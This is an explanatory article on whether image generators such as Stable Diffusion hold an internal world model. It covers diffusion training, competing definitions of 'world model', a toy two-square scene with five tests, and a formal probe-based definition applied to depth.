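# When does an image generator's internal scene structure count as a world model?

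## How does an image generator make a picture, and what is in dispute?

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Newer ones also accept pictures as input, such as a photograph the user wants to alter. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), that company's users alone generate 4 billion images a week.

Image generators learn mostly from flat pictures with captions. The training data usually doesn't include information such as a car's distance from the camera or the sun's position. Yet the pictures they produce tend to look like consistent views of a three-dimensional place, where near objects appear larger and partly hide distant ones. Researchers disagree about whether something inside the generator amounts to a model of that place.

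### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a convenient example because anyone can download it and look inside. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) used version 1 to study this question in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, because its training included no explicit depth information, whereas the next version used depth. Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, so it removes noise from a compressed form of the picture instead of from the pixels.

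An autoencoder compresses pictures using two networks. The encoder turns a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder turns such a grid back into a picture. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Visual Generation in the New Era*), and processing that many repeatedly takes a lot of computation. Stable Diffusion's encoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight, leaving a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, or 16,384 numbers in all.

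During training, a program takes the latent of a real picture and mixes random noise into it:

$$z_t = a_t\,z + b_t\,\varepsilon$$

Here $z$ is the clean latent, $\varepsilon$ is a grid of the same size, filled with normally distributed random numbers, and $z_t$ is the noisy mixture. A fixed schedule sets the weights $a_t$ and $b_t$ for each noise level $t$. At the lowest level $a_t$ is close to 1 and $b_t$ is close to 0, so the picture is almost intact. At the highest level the values are reversed. Stable Diffusion keeps $a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$ so that the spread of the numbers stays about the same. With $a_t = 0.6$ and $b_t = 0.8$, for example, roughly a third of the variation in the mixture comes from the picture.

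A second network, much larger than the autoencoder, then receives the mixture, the noise level and the caption, and has to predict the noise. Its training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z,\varepsilon,t}\Big[\big\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau(y)) \big\rVert^2\Big]$$

The network is $\varepsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. The caption is $y$, and the text encoder $\tau$ converts it into lists of numbers. The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared errors over all cells of the grid, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training pictures, noise draws and noise levels.

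A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the picture, because the first equation can be solved for the clean latent. Given a predicted noise $\hat\varepsilon$, the implied clean latent is $\hat z = (z_t - b_t\hat\varepsilon)/a_t$. When there is little noise, the network only has to clean up texture. When there is a lot, the mixture contains only faint traces of the original, and the network has to work from those, the caption and whatever regularities its training pictures had in common. The loss has no term for depth, objects or light at any noise level, so if the network represents them, it does so because they help it predict the noise.

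To make a new picture, the program runs the process backwards. It starts from a latent of pure noise. In each denoising step, the network predicts the noise in the current latent, and a fixed rule, the sampler, uses the prediction to compute a slightly cleaner latent. After the last step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels. Early diffusion models needed hundreds to thousands of steps, and better samplers later cut the number by a factor of ten without changing the training. Chen and colleagues used 15 steps for the pictures in their study. Many samplers add no randomness after the start, so the same prompt and starting noise give the same picture. A researcher can therefore run the program twice, change one thing inside the network the second time, and attribute any difference in the picture to that change.

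The prompt enters at every step. In Stable Diffusion the text encoder comes from CLIP, a model whose makers trained it to match pictures with captions. Layers of a type known as cross-attention let each cell of the grid compare itself with each word of the prompt and take in information from the words that fit. Most generators then exaggerate the effect of the prompt. The network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without, and the program moves past the first in the direction that leads away from the second:

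$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{without}} + w\,(\varepsilon_{\text{with}} - \varepsilon_{\text{without}})$$

A larger guidance weight $w$ gives pictures that follow the prompt more closely and vary less.

The noise-predicting network comes in two main designs. Stable Diffusion 1 uses a convolutional U-Net, which combines neighbouring cells, shrinking the grid in stages and then enlarging it. It also has some attention layers, which connect distant cells. A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches and exchanges information among all of them in every layer. According to Wu and colleagues, who compared ten technical reports from April 2025 to April 2026, transformers have almost entirely replaced U-Nets in leading systems.

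The same reports show that most newer systems train with flow matching, which changes the training target. Flow matching mixes the picture $z$ and noise $\varepsilon$ along a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,\varepsilon$, and trains the network to predict the difference $z - \varepsilon$, which is the direction from the noise to the picture. Straighter paths need fewer steps. The change matters little to the world-model question, because the target still contains only picture and noise.

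Another family of generators, called autoregressive, works without denoising. An autoregressive generator represents a picture as a sequence of tokens, each from a fixed codebook of visual fragments, and predicts them one after another, as a language model predicts words. In hybrid systems, an autoregressive model determines the content and a diffusion model renders it.

### The generators of late 2026, and what their makers disclose

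Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* ranks 165 generators by Elo rating, a score that rises when people prefer a system's picture to a rival's. On 29 September 2026, two versions of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 led with 1195 and 1189 points, followed by OpenAI's older GPT Image 2, SpaceXAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0, Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.6, Google's Nano Banana 2 and Meta's Muse Image. The exact order deserves little weight. Microsoft's model was fifth on this list, but Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reports that it was second on a competing one in August. The September list also lacks two newer releases, Google's Nano Banana 2.1, whose entry in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* is dated 6 October, and OpenAI's Images 2.6 of 4 November.

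For research on the inside of these systems, the column on weights matters more. Researchers who have a generator's weights can run the network on their own machines and record and alter what each layer computes, rather than only send prompts and look at pictures. The highest-ranked entry with an open-weights label, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, stood 18th with 1035 points. On the usual Elo scale, its gap to the leader means that people would prefer the leader's picture about 72 times in 100. Other generators with public weights include Ideogram 4.0, FLUX.2 [dev] from Black Forest Labs, Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 and the Stable Diffusion series.

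| Generator | Place and rating, 29 September 2026 | Public weights | Known design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (April 2026) | 3rd, 1171 | no | almost nothing |
| Nano Banana 2 (February 2026) | 6th, 1124 | no | builds on the language model Gemini 3 Flash |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 (September 2025) | 76th, 944 | yes | autoregressive model with a flow-matching part for the image |
| Qwen Image (August 2025) | 105th, 888 | yes | diffusion transformer; a vision-language model reads the prompt |
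| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (October 2022) | 165th, 455 | yes | latent diffusion with a U-Net |

The last model on the list is Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the version whose internals Chen and colleagues examined. It is widely used, but it is four years old and its network design differs from that of today's generators. Current systems may have scene structure that it lacks. Finding a piece of scene structure in it is a reason to look for the same structure in other systems, but doesn't show that they have it.

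Closed systems pose a further difficulty because several of them contain more than an image network. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) describes an image model based on Gemini 3 Pro, a general model that reasons over text and pictures, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) describes Nano Banana 2 as based on the same kind of model. kv.by's *Представлена новая версия ИИ-модели Nano Banana 2.1* reports that Nano Banana 2.1 offers three levels of reasoning, and Clubic's *Google lance Nano Banana 2.1* reports that it can use Google's web and image search to depict a real monument or product accurately. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Images 2.6 lets developers control how much the model plans a scene before it generates anything.

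The companies mostly don't disclose how these parts fit together. Wu and colleagues conjecture that in OpenAI's and Google's products, a strong vision-language model first plans and rewrites the request, a separate image network then renders it, and a checking step sends bad results back before the user sees them. They infer this from how the products behave and label it as speculation. Other systems document some of this arrangement. In JoyAI-Image, a language model with 8 billion weights passes its internal results to a diffusion transformer with 16 billion. Wan-Image uses a small language model to rewrite short prompts into long, detailed ones and a larger model that reasons step by step to handle complicated requests. Wu and colleagues add that, with short prompts, quality often depends more on the rewriting module than on the size of the image network.

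Suppose a user asks for "a street just after the rain" and gets a picture with wet asphalt, puddles and the upside-down reflection of a shop sign. The image network may have produced the reflection from its own representation of the street. It is equally possible that a language model added "puddles that reflect the shop signs" to the prompt and the image network followed that instruction. We can't tell from the picture which happened, so good output from a closed system is evidence about the whole product, and only indirectly about the part that makes the image.

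### The vocabulary, with a street as the example

Suppose the prompt is "a car in the street" and the picture will show a red car in front of a bakery, in low sun.

A *scene variable* is a fact about the depicted scene, such as the car being nearer to the viewer than the bakery, rather than a pixel value, such as a certain pixel being dark red.

*Surface statistics* are regularities among pixels, textures and words that a network can learn without representing the scene they depict. For example, photographs of cars usually have a dark band under the wheels, so a network can learn to paint a dark band under anything car-shaped. The band will look like a shadow even if the network does not represent where the sun is.

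An *activation* is the set of numbers that the network computes at an internal layer for a given input. In one layer of Stable Diffusion, the grid cell where the car's bonnet is forming has several hundred such numbers, and they change with every denoising step.

A *probe* is a small model, usually linear, that predicts a scene variable from activations. In the street picture, it multiplies the numbers at each cell by fixed weights and adds the results to estimate how far away that part of the street is. The researcher fits the weights on some pictures and tests them on others. A layer holds so many numbers that a probe may find a pattern in them by luck, so Chen and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to a copy of the network with random weights as a baseline. Even a probe that beats this baseline shows only a correlation. The car's distance may be readable at a layer even if later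 layers do not use it.

An *intervention* is a change that a researcher makes to activations during generation to see how it affects the picture. In the street example, the researcher would alter the activations halfway through so that the probe places the car further to the left, keep the prompt and starting noise the same, and check where the car appears in the finished picture.

### The dispute

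There are two competing accounts of how an image generator turns a prompt into a picture. In the first, the network combines learned visual patterns, such as which textures border each other and which shapes go with which words, at what size and height in the frame. A street looks deep because many such patterns combine, without the network representing the street as a place. In the second, the network first works out a scene, with a car here and a wall some way behind it, and then draws what that scene would look like. Chen and colleagues open with nearly this choice, and after reading depth from Stable Diffusion's activations and altering it, they argue for the second account, at least for simple geometry. Wu and colleagues are closer to the first. They point out that a basic generator given "a red cube to the left of a blue sphere" may return an attractive picture with the two objects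 in the wrong relation, and they see failures of spatial and physical reasoning in much stronger systems as a sign of statistical correlation. A coherent picture is compatible with either account, and so is the training loss, which falls whenever the network predicts noise better, however it does so. Each account may also hold for a different part of the same picture, since a network could work out the depth of the street but paint the shadows from patterns alone. Researchers also disagree about how much of the scene the network must represent before it counts as having a "world model", and at least five different criteria are in use.

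## What do people mean by a world model?

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people think by running small-scale models of reality in their heads. An engineer can test a ship's design on a model in a tank, which costs less than building the ship, and Craik thought the nervous system tries out alternatives in much the same way. *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay from Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, traces the term "world model" to this proposal. *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, a Cambridge thesis on Craik, separates several ideas in the proposal, including that a model resembles its target in structure and that its core function is prediction. Much of the current disagreement about world models arises because some researchers care most about structure and others about prediction.

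### Models that predict for an agent

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built a predictive model for a program that plays a racing game. They recorded 10,000 drives by a program that acted at random. On these recordings they trained a vision network to compress each video frame into 32 numbers, $z_t$, and a memory network to predict the numbers for the next frame:

$$P(z_{t+1} \mid a_t, z_t, h_t)$$

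Here $t$ counts moments in the game instead of noise levels, $a_t$ is the player's action (steering, accelerating or braking), and $h_t$ is the memory network's summary of what has happened so far. A controller with only 867 adjustable numbers chose the actions. When it received only the vision network's output, it averaged 632 points over 100 trials and wobbled through sharp corners. Adding the memory network's summary raised the average to 906, above the 900 points at which the game counts as solved. Some of that gain may not come from prediction, since a slightly larger controller reached 788 with vision alone. For a second game, the controller trained entirely inside the memory network's predictions and was then transferred to the real game.

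Ha and Schmidhuber use "world model" to mean the two networks together. A still-image generator resembles only the vision network, which they note captures a single moment and has little predictive power.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun also defines a world model by what it predicts for an agent. The blog post *world models* (2026) writes out his 2024 definition as an encoder and a predictor:

$$h_t = \mathrm{Enc}(x_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(h_t,\, s_t,\, a_t,\, z_t)$$

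The observation $x_t$ might be a video frame. The state $s_t$ is the model's estimate of the current state of the world, $a_t$ is again an action, and $z_t$ now represents whatever the model can't know in advance. The predictor outputs a state, so the model never has to draw anything. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason like animals and humans* explains why with the example of a driver, who has to anticipate the other cars but not the position of every leaf on the trees beside the road. On this view, an image generator spends its capacity on details like the leaves. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory agrees in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) that exact pixels should not be the final goal, but defends reconstruction as a check because a bad reconstruction reveals what information a compressed representation has lost.

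### Models that only describe

Researchers who study the inside of networks often use the term for something more modest. In *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) asks whether networks trained to produce text represent the world that the text describes, a question that involves no player or robot. In a blog post the same year, Andreas arranged possible models on a scale according to the questions they can answer. Melanie Mitchell uses the solar system to explain this scale in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*.

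The lowest level is a lookup table, a memorised list of answers to a fixed set of questions. The next is a map. From a map of the solar system we can work out which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. We can work that out with an orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, but not how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five per cent heavier. For that we need a simulator, which computes the motion from the forces.

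Mitchell adds that all of these are tools and need a user, and that nobody understands well what the user is inside a brain or a network. In an image generator, the obvious candidate is the later layers, which turn the earlier layers' output into a picture. Researchers can test whether these later layers use an internal map.

### Where a still picture fits

*Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a world model's abilities into two kinds. World reconstruction means inferring a scene from a few views and producing a new view of it, $p(o_{\text{new}} \mid o_1, \dots, o_n)$, where each $o$ is an observation of the same unchanged scene. World simulation means predicting the next observation from earlier observations and actions. Reconstruction involves no passage of time. An image generator that accepts pictures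 can attempt it, for example by turning a photograph of a street into the view from the opposite pavement.

*Visual Generation in the New Era*, by Wu and colleagues, sorts generators into five levels. Level 1 is plain text-to-image generation. Level 2 adds an explicit condition, such as a depth map, and level 3 adds rich context, such as several reference pictures or a history of edits. Level 4 puts the generator in a loop that plans, checks and decides when to stop. The paper reserves "world modelling" for level 5, which it labels as future. A generator at that level would show what would actually happen after a given action. The paper's best examples are playable video worlds, but it also describes a version for still images, which would respect gravity, the behaviour of fluids and the properties of materials.

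*OpenWorldLib* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires perception, simulation of actions and long-term memory. It excludes text-to-video generators because they take in no complex perceptual input, though it grants that they show some understanding of physics. The same objection would apply to text-to-image generators.

| Sense of "world model" | Does it demand time or action? | Could a still-image generator satisfy it? |
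|---|---|---|
| Craik's small-scale model | yes, to try out alternatives | the shared structure only |
| Learned simulator for a game player | both | no, it could supply the vision part at most |
| LeCun's predictor of the next state | both | no |
| Map | neither | yes |
| Orrery | time | no |
| Simulator | usually both | only for what-if questions about a motionless scene |
| World reconstruction | neither | yes, if it accepts pictures |
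| World simulation | both | only by drawing a single "after" picture |
| Level 5 of visual generation | usually both | in the still-image version |

World Labs divides systems by output instead. Renderers produce pictures, simulators produce states and planners produce actions. Image and video generators are renderers, which the essay describes as producing "what a viewer would see, not what is". *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* objects that such a division classifies a system's output and leaves open what is inside it. The objection also applies to the five levels. Stable Diffusion belongs at level 1 because of how people use it, but it could still contain a map of the street it is drawing.

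### Two squares on a row

A very small world makes it easier to tell apart the things a generator might have inside it. This world is a row of twelve cells with a red square and a blue square on it, each three cells wide. One square is nearer to the viewer and hides whatever it covers. Each square can start at any of ten cells and either can be in front, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 scenes.

The 200 scenes produce only 144 different pictures. The squares overlap in 44 of the 100 pairs of positions, and swapping the depth order there changes the picture, which gives 88 pictures. In the other 56 pairs the squares don't overlap, so both depth orders give the same picture. Someone who sees only the picture can tell which square is in front in 88 scenes and has a 50% chance of guessing correctly in the other 112, so they will be right 72% of the time on average, at best.

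Suppose three generators each receive a request number from 1 to 200 that stands for a scene. The numbering is shuffled, so you can't tell from the number where the squares are.

The *lookup table* stores the 144 pictures, or 1,728 coloured or empty cells, and a list that matches each request number to a picture.

The *idle-scene generator* converts the request number into three values: red's position, blue's position and which square is in front. A separate part of the program then fetches the picture from a lookup table without using these values.

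The *drawing generator* computes the same three values and uses them to paint the rear square on an empty row and then the front square over it.

All three return the correct picture for all 200 requests, so we can't tell them apart by their pictures. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) make the same point about noughts and crosses in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*. A program could predict every board perfectly from a table of move sequences, but it would be unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game.

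### The five criteria

*Decodability* means that a simple probe can read the scene variables from the generator's activations, including for scenes it wasn't fitted on. The lookup table fails this criterion because it contains only the shuffled request number before the picture appears, so fitting the probe on request 17 doesn't help with request 18. In the other two generators, the probe reads all three values. It gets the depth order right even when the squares don't overlap, which no probe could do from the finished picture.

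*Causal use* further requires that changing the internal variable changes the picture to match. Suppose red starts at cell 2 and a researcher sets its position to 6 during generation. The drawing generator now paints red in cells 6 to 8, while the idle-scene generator returns the old picture. The lookup table has no variable for red's position. We could change its request number, but that would just be asking for another picture.

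*Counterfactual consistency* requires that, after one change to a scene, everything that depends on that change also changes and everything else stays the same. Suppose a red square covers cells 2 to 4, in front of a blue square in cells 3 to 5, so that only one blue cell is visible. If the red square moves to cells 6 to 8, the whole blue square should be visible in cells 3 to 5, and cell 2 should be empty. A faulty generator might move the red square correctly, and so pass the test for causal use, but fail this one by leaving cells 3 and 4 blank because it never represented the hidden part of the blue square.

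Under the criterion of *compact factors*, a generator should store the scene in a small number of separately adjustable variables. The test is to count the variables needed to describe the scene and check that each can change while the others stay fixed. Three are enough here: red's position, blue's position, and the depth order. A less compact generator might keep a twelve-cell map of where red is, another for blue, and one number for the depth order. It can still draw every scene correctly, but it stores 25 numbers, and moving red from cell 2 to cell 6 means changing six of them together. If only one changes, the square breaks up. Compact storage becomes more useful as scenes grow. A third square raises the number of scenes from 200 to 6,000, but a generator with compact storage needs only one more position and a longer depth order.

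*Novel inference* requires the internal scene to yield correct facts about situations that the training data did not show. Suppose that training left out the 20 scenes in which both squares occupy the same cells, so no training picture had only one visible square. A researcher then sets both positions to 5, with red in front. The correct picture shows red alone, and blue should reappear in the same place when red moves away. The drawing generator gets this right because its painting rule works the same way for any pair of positions. The lookup table fails because none of its 124 remaining pictures shows red alone.

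Some of these criteria imply others. Counterfactual consistency implies causal use as long as the researcher changes the internal variable. If the researcher changes only the request, the original lookup table also passes, because it already holds the right picture for every edited scene. Novel inference implies causal use when the answer is a picture, because the generator has to compute the picture from the internal scene. Compact factors normally imply decodability, since a probe can easily read a few separate variables, but they don't imply causal use, as the idle-scene generator shows. Causal use guarantees only that the information is present somewhere. Later layers could use red's position even if it were stored in a form too tangled for a linear probe to read.

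The other four criteria together don't imply novel inference. For example, a generator could compute the three values and then use them to look up one of the 124 pictures it was trained on. If a researcher changed red's position, the generator would produce the correct new picture whenever the resulting scene was in training, but would fail on scenes that training left out.

| Generator | Decodability | Causal use | Counterfactual consistency | Compact factors | Novel inference |
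|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | no | no | no | no | no |
| Idle-scene generator | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Three values used to look up trained pictures | yes | yes | yes, among trained scenes | yes | no |
| Painting from a 25-number map | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Drawing generator | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Real networks will rarely give such clean answers, since a generator can pass a test in most pictures and fail it in the rest.

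When the squares don't overlap, both depth orders produce the same training picture, so training on pictures alone doesn't reward a generator for storing the order. Two generators could produce the same 144 pictures but put different squares in front when a researcher slides one over the other. The same problem arises with photographs.

### How much should the term demand?

Li and colleagues argue for a weak definition, under which a network has a world model if it represents the current state of the world in some nontrivial way. They give formal conditions for this and identify it with Andreas's map. They don't require the network to simulate actions, and leave that to future work. Their main reason is practical, since researchers argue heatedly about world models without agreeing on what the term means, but can settle a modest claim with probes and interventions. A definition based on the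 network's internals also helps address what people usually want to know, which is whether good performance has any chance of carrying over to new cases.

A weak definition can count trivial structure as a world model. If decodability were sufficient, the idle-scene generator would have a world model that makes no difference to anything it draws. Li and colleagues therefore treat causal effect as a further condition.

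Researchers in robotics mostly want a strong definition. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* would reserve the term for systems that maintain an internal state, model how it changes over time and make testable predictions, because looser use would dilute the term. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines a world model by its ability to predict change in a form that supports decisions. It treats turning the state back into a picture as optional, although producing a picture is an image generator's main job. This emphasis on prediction fits Craik's original idea, in which models were for trying things out. It also fits what people hope to gain from a world model. *Critiques of World Models* (2025) gives the example of a mountaineer who could use knowledge of how terrain hides people to lead an ambush.

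That benefit doesn't always depend on predicting events over time. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan. When researchers from Harvard and MIT blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance collapsed. A consistent street map would have helped it find detours, even though a street map doesn't show change over time. The model lacked something closer to novel inference than to a sense of time.

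For still images, the strong definition combines two requirements that are better kept separate. The first is that the model predicts the consequences of a change, many of which are immediate. If the lamp moves, the shadow should move too, and if the red car slides away, the rest of the blue one should appear. Counterfactual consistency and novel inference test for this, and they are much harder to satisfy than decodability. The second is that the model predicts what happens next. A generator could pass all five tests on the street picture without representing where the red car will be a second later.

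## How can the definition be made precise enough to test?

Li and colleagues write their weak definition as a set of equations between functions. A researcher can use them to say what a probe on a generator has to show and which results would not be enough.

### From a world to a reading

The definition starts with a network that computes a function $f: X \to Y$, from input data to outputs. The inputs come from a world $W$ through an observation function $\alpha: W \to X$. In one of the paper's examples, Radford and colleagues trained a network in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Here $W$ contains the reviewers and their feelings, $\alpha$ is the process of writing and collecting reviews, $X$ is the text so far and $Y$ is the next character. Nobody could write down this $W$ or $\alpha$ mathematically, but knowing something about $W$, such as whether a reviewer was pleased,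 is enough.

To look inside the network, we split it at a layer. The part before the split, $f_1: X \to Z$, computes the activations $Z$, and the part after it, $f_2: Z \to Y$, turns them into the output. The whole network is $f = f_2 \circ f_1$, which means applying $f_1$ first and then $f_2$.

The model $M$ is a space of possible values for the variables of interest. Two functions lead to it: $\varphi_1: W \to M$ picks out a fact about the world, and $g: Z \to M$ reads a value from the activations. $Z$ contains a world model if the two agree:

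$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

In the review network, $M$ is the writer's mood. A person can judge the mood from the review, which gives $\varphi_1$. We can run the text through the network and read a single number in one layer, which gives $g$. Radford and colleagues found that this number predicted mood as well as the best methods of the time.

Real networks satisfy such equations only approximately, and Li and colleagues let the context determine how close the match must be. If the match is well above chance but imperfect, they take it as evidence of a world model that explains only part of what the network does. They give the example of a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. It represents the state of the board but also relies on brittle rules of thumb.

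### Why both maps have to be simple

Without restrictions on $\varphi_1$, every network would qualify. We could pick any function $g$, such as the square of the third activation plus the eighth, and define $\varphi_1$ as its output. The equation would hold by definition, even for a network with random weights. Li and colleagues therefore require $\varphi_1$ to come from a class $\mathcal{F}_W$ of simple functions, chosen in advance. When the world is too complicated to describe mathematically, they suggest functions that a person can understand, such as how far away something is. They admit that this class is vague, but researchers can ask human labellers to apply it.

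Restricting $\varphi_1$ alone isn't enough, because a complicated $g$ could supply scene structure that the generator lacks. For example, a $g$ with its own list of the 200 two-square scenes could convert the lookup table's shuffled request number into the positions of both squares. The equation would hold, but we would learn only that the generator had not lost the request number. So $g$ also has to come from a restricted class, $\mathcal{F}_Z$, which might contain single activations, linear functions or very small networks.

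Intervention tests need this restriction too. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines a common test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher looks for a reversible map that turns the activations into new coordinates, one of which corresponds to a variable in the algorithm, then copies that coordinate's value from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, a map that passes this test exists for any network and any algorithm. In its experiments, nonlinear maps passed perfectly on language models with random weights, which could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on a fully trained model.

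Most researchers choose linear functions, but *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports complaints both that linear maps are too permissive and that they are needlessly restrictive. For instance, some small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store them in a clearly nonlinear form.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that linear probes are too permissive. A layer with enough random features lets a linear probe read almost any smoothly varying quantity. In their simulation with two hidden variables, a probe read both from an untrained network about 100 units wide as well as from a trained one. They propose also predicting in the opposite direction, from the scene variables $z$ to the activations $F$:

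$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F - (Az + \mu)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F - \mathbb{E}F\rVert^2}$$

Here $A$ and $\mu$ are the weights and constants of the best linear prediction. The reverse score is the share of the activations' variation that the scene variables account for. If the total variance in a layer is 100 and depth accounts for 2 of it, the reverse score is 0.02, even if a probe can read depth perfectly. For DINOv3, a vision network that learns from unlabelled pictures, a probe explained 88% of the variation in the positions of people and animals in simple drawings. The reverse score was only 0.18, though still higher than the 0.02 for an untrained copy.

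Kutluozen and colleagues reserve "linear world model" for networks in which the scene variables dominate the activations, and they don't expect general-purpose networks to meet that standard. There is even less reason to expect an image generator to meet it for depth, because its layers also have to carry colour and texture. The reverse score is more useful as a measure of how prominent depth is than as a test the generator must pass.

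### Conditions that rule out trivial cases

Even a simple $g$ can succeed for uninteresting reasons. The input may already contain the information in a readable form, or the task may require the output to contain it. Li and colleagues add a condition for each case.

A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read it from the input:

$$\text{there is no } h_X \in \mathcal{F}_X \text{ with } h_X = g \circ f_1$$

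This excludes more than one might think. Counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of social and geographical facts, so finding such facts inside a language model doesn't show that its layers computed them. Li and colleagues also cite a theorem by Floris Takens that, for a system with $n$ variables that changes over time, $2n+1$ successive readings of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the whole state. A swinging pendulum has two variables, angle and speed, so five readings of the angle would do. A network that receives these readings and represents the pendulum's state may only be passing on information already in its input.

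A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function can read it from the output:

$$\text{there is no } h_Y \in \mathcal{F}_Y \text{ with } h_Y \circ f_2 = g$$

Suppose red is fully visible in cells 6, 7 and 8 of the row of twelve. Adding up these cell numbers and dividing by three gives red's middle cell, 7. This is a linear function of the picture, so red's position isn't emergent in such cases. But when the squares are apart, no function of the picture can recover their depth order, so a generator that stored the order anyway would have an emergent model under any choice of $\mathcal{F}_Y$.

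A world model is *causal* if it determines some aspect $A$ of the output. Let $q: Y \to A$ read that aspect from the output and $\varphi_2: M \to A$ predict it from the model. Then the condition is

$$q \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$$

and the aspect has to vary from one input to another. In the review network, $A$ is the mood of the text that the network writes. When Radford and colleagues fixed the mood activation at one value, the network wrote positive reviews, and when they fixed it at another, it wrote negative ones.

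Checking this equation only on ordinary runs doesn't establish causation. In the idle-scene generator, the stored position has no effect on the picture, yet whenever red is visible, it appears exactly where the probe reads it. The equation fails only when a researcher changes the stored position. Li and colleagues therefore suggest testing it on activations that no normal input produces, such as those an intervention creates.

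A model is *causally complete* if it determines the entire output, meaning that some function $\varphi_2: M \to Y$ satisfies $\varphi_2 \circ g = f_2$. The drawing generator's model is causally complete because its three values determine all twelve cells. Li and colleagues expect to find complete models only in networks trained on small artificial tasks, such as addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. A model is *local* if the equations hold only for some part $W'$ of the world. They speculate that local models are the most we can hope for in general-purpose systems.

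### The terms applied to a depth probe

The examples in Li and colleagues' paper come from text, board games, digit recognition and robotics, so applying its terms to a diffusion model takes some interpretation. The readings in this table and the analysis that follows do not come from the paper.

| Term | Reading for a depth probe on a diffusion model |
|---|---|
| World $W$ | the scene that the finished picture will depict |
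| Observation $\alpha$ | in training, a camera, compression and added noise; in generation, nothing comparable |
| Input $X$ | the starting noise and the prompt |
| Activations $Z$ | the numbers at a layer in one denoising step, plus everything that bypasses that layer |
| Output $Y$ | the finished picture |
| Model $M$ | a depth map, with one distance for each part of the picture |
| Map $\varphi_1$ | the distances that a person or a depth estimator would assign |
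| Map $g$ | a linear probe that applies the same weights at every grid cell |
| Learned | no linear map reads the depth map from the noise and the prompt |
| Emergent | no linear map reads the depth map from the finished picture |
| Causal | after an intervention, the picture's depth matches the probe's new reading |
| Causally complete | the depth map alone fixes the picture, which is false because colours also vary |
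| Local | the equations hold for photographs of places but perhaps not for flat drawings |

The equations work only if $Z$ includes everything that the rest of the computation uses. In Stable Diffusion, shortcut connections carry earlier activations around the middle of the U-Net, and the sampler carries the current latent around the entire network. If a researcher edits depth at a single layer, information about the old depth may still reach the picture by these routes. Li and colleagues describe this problem in the Othello network, where editing several layers worked better than editing one. A failed edit at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a generator ignores depth.

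The local condition already applies to the evidence on Stable Diffusion. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures for their study, and their results concern the 617 they kept. The pictures they removed included visibly corrupted ones and ones without any depth, such as black-and-white comic art.

### What is the world when the input is noise?

During training, the image shows a real scene, such as a street, so we could measure distances in the street with a laser and compare them with the probe's reading. This comparison isn't possible during generation, because the image starts from random noise and a prompt like "a car in the street" doesn't describe a particular street.

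The best candidate for $W$ is the scene that the finished picture will depict. If the sampler adds no randomness, the noise and the prompt determine the picture, and hence as much of the scene as the picture shows. But this reverses the usual order, because the input now determines the world instead of recording it. If $D$ is a function that estimates depth from a picture, the basic requirement becomes

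$$g \circ f_1 = D \circ f_2 \circ f_1$$

The probe's reading partway through generation has to match the depth of the finished picture. Chen and colleagues ran this kind of test, using the depth estimator MiDaS as $D$. A match shows that the network sets the picture's depth in advance. Its internal depth map is then more like an architect's plan than a surveyor's map, because the scene doesn't exist until the network has drawn it. The definition requires only that the map have the right structure and guide what follows, and a plan can do both.

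With this choice of $W$, the probe's score depends on the estimator, so a generator with perfectly consistent depth would score lower wherever MiDaS is wrong. This $W$ also excludes any fact that the picture doesn't determine, such as the depth order of two squares that don't overlap. A generator might store that order, but labels computed from the picture could not confirm it.

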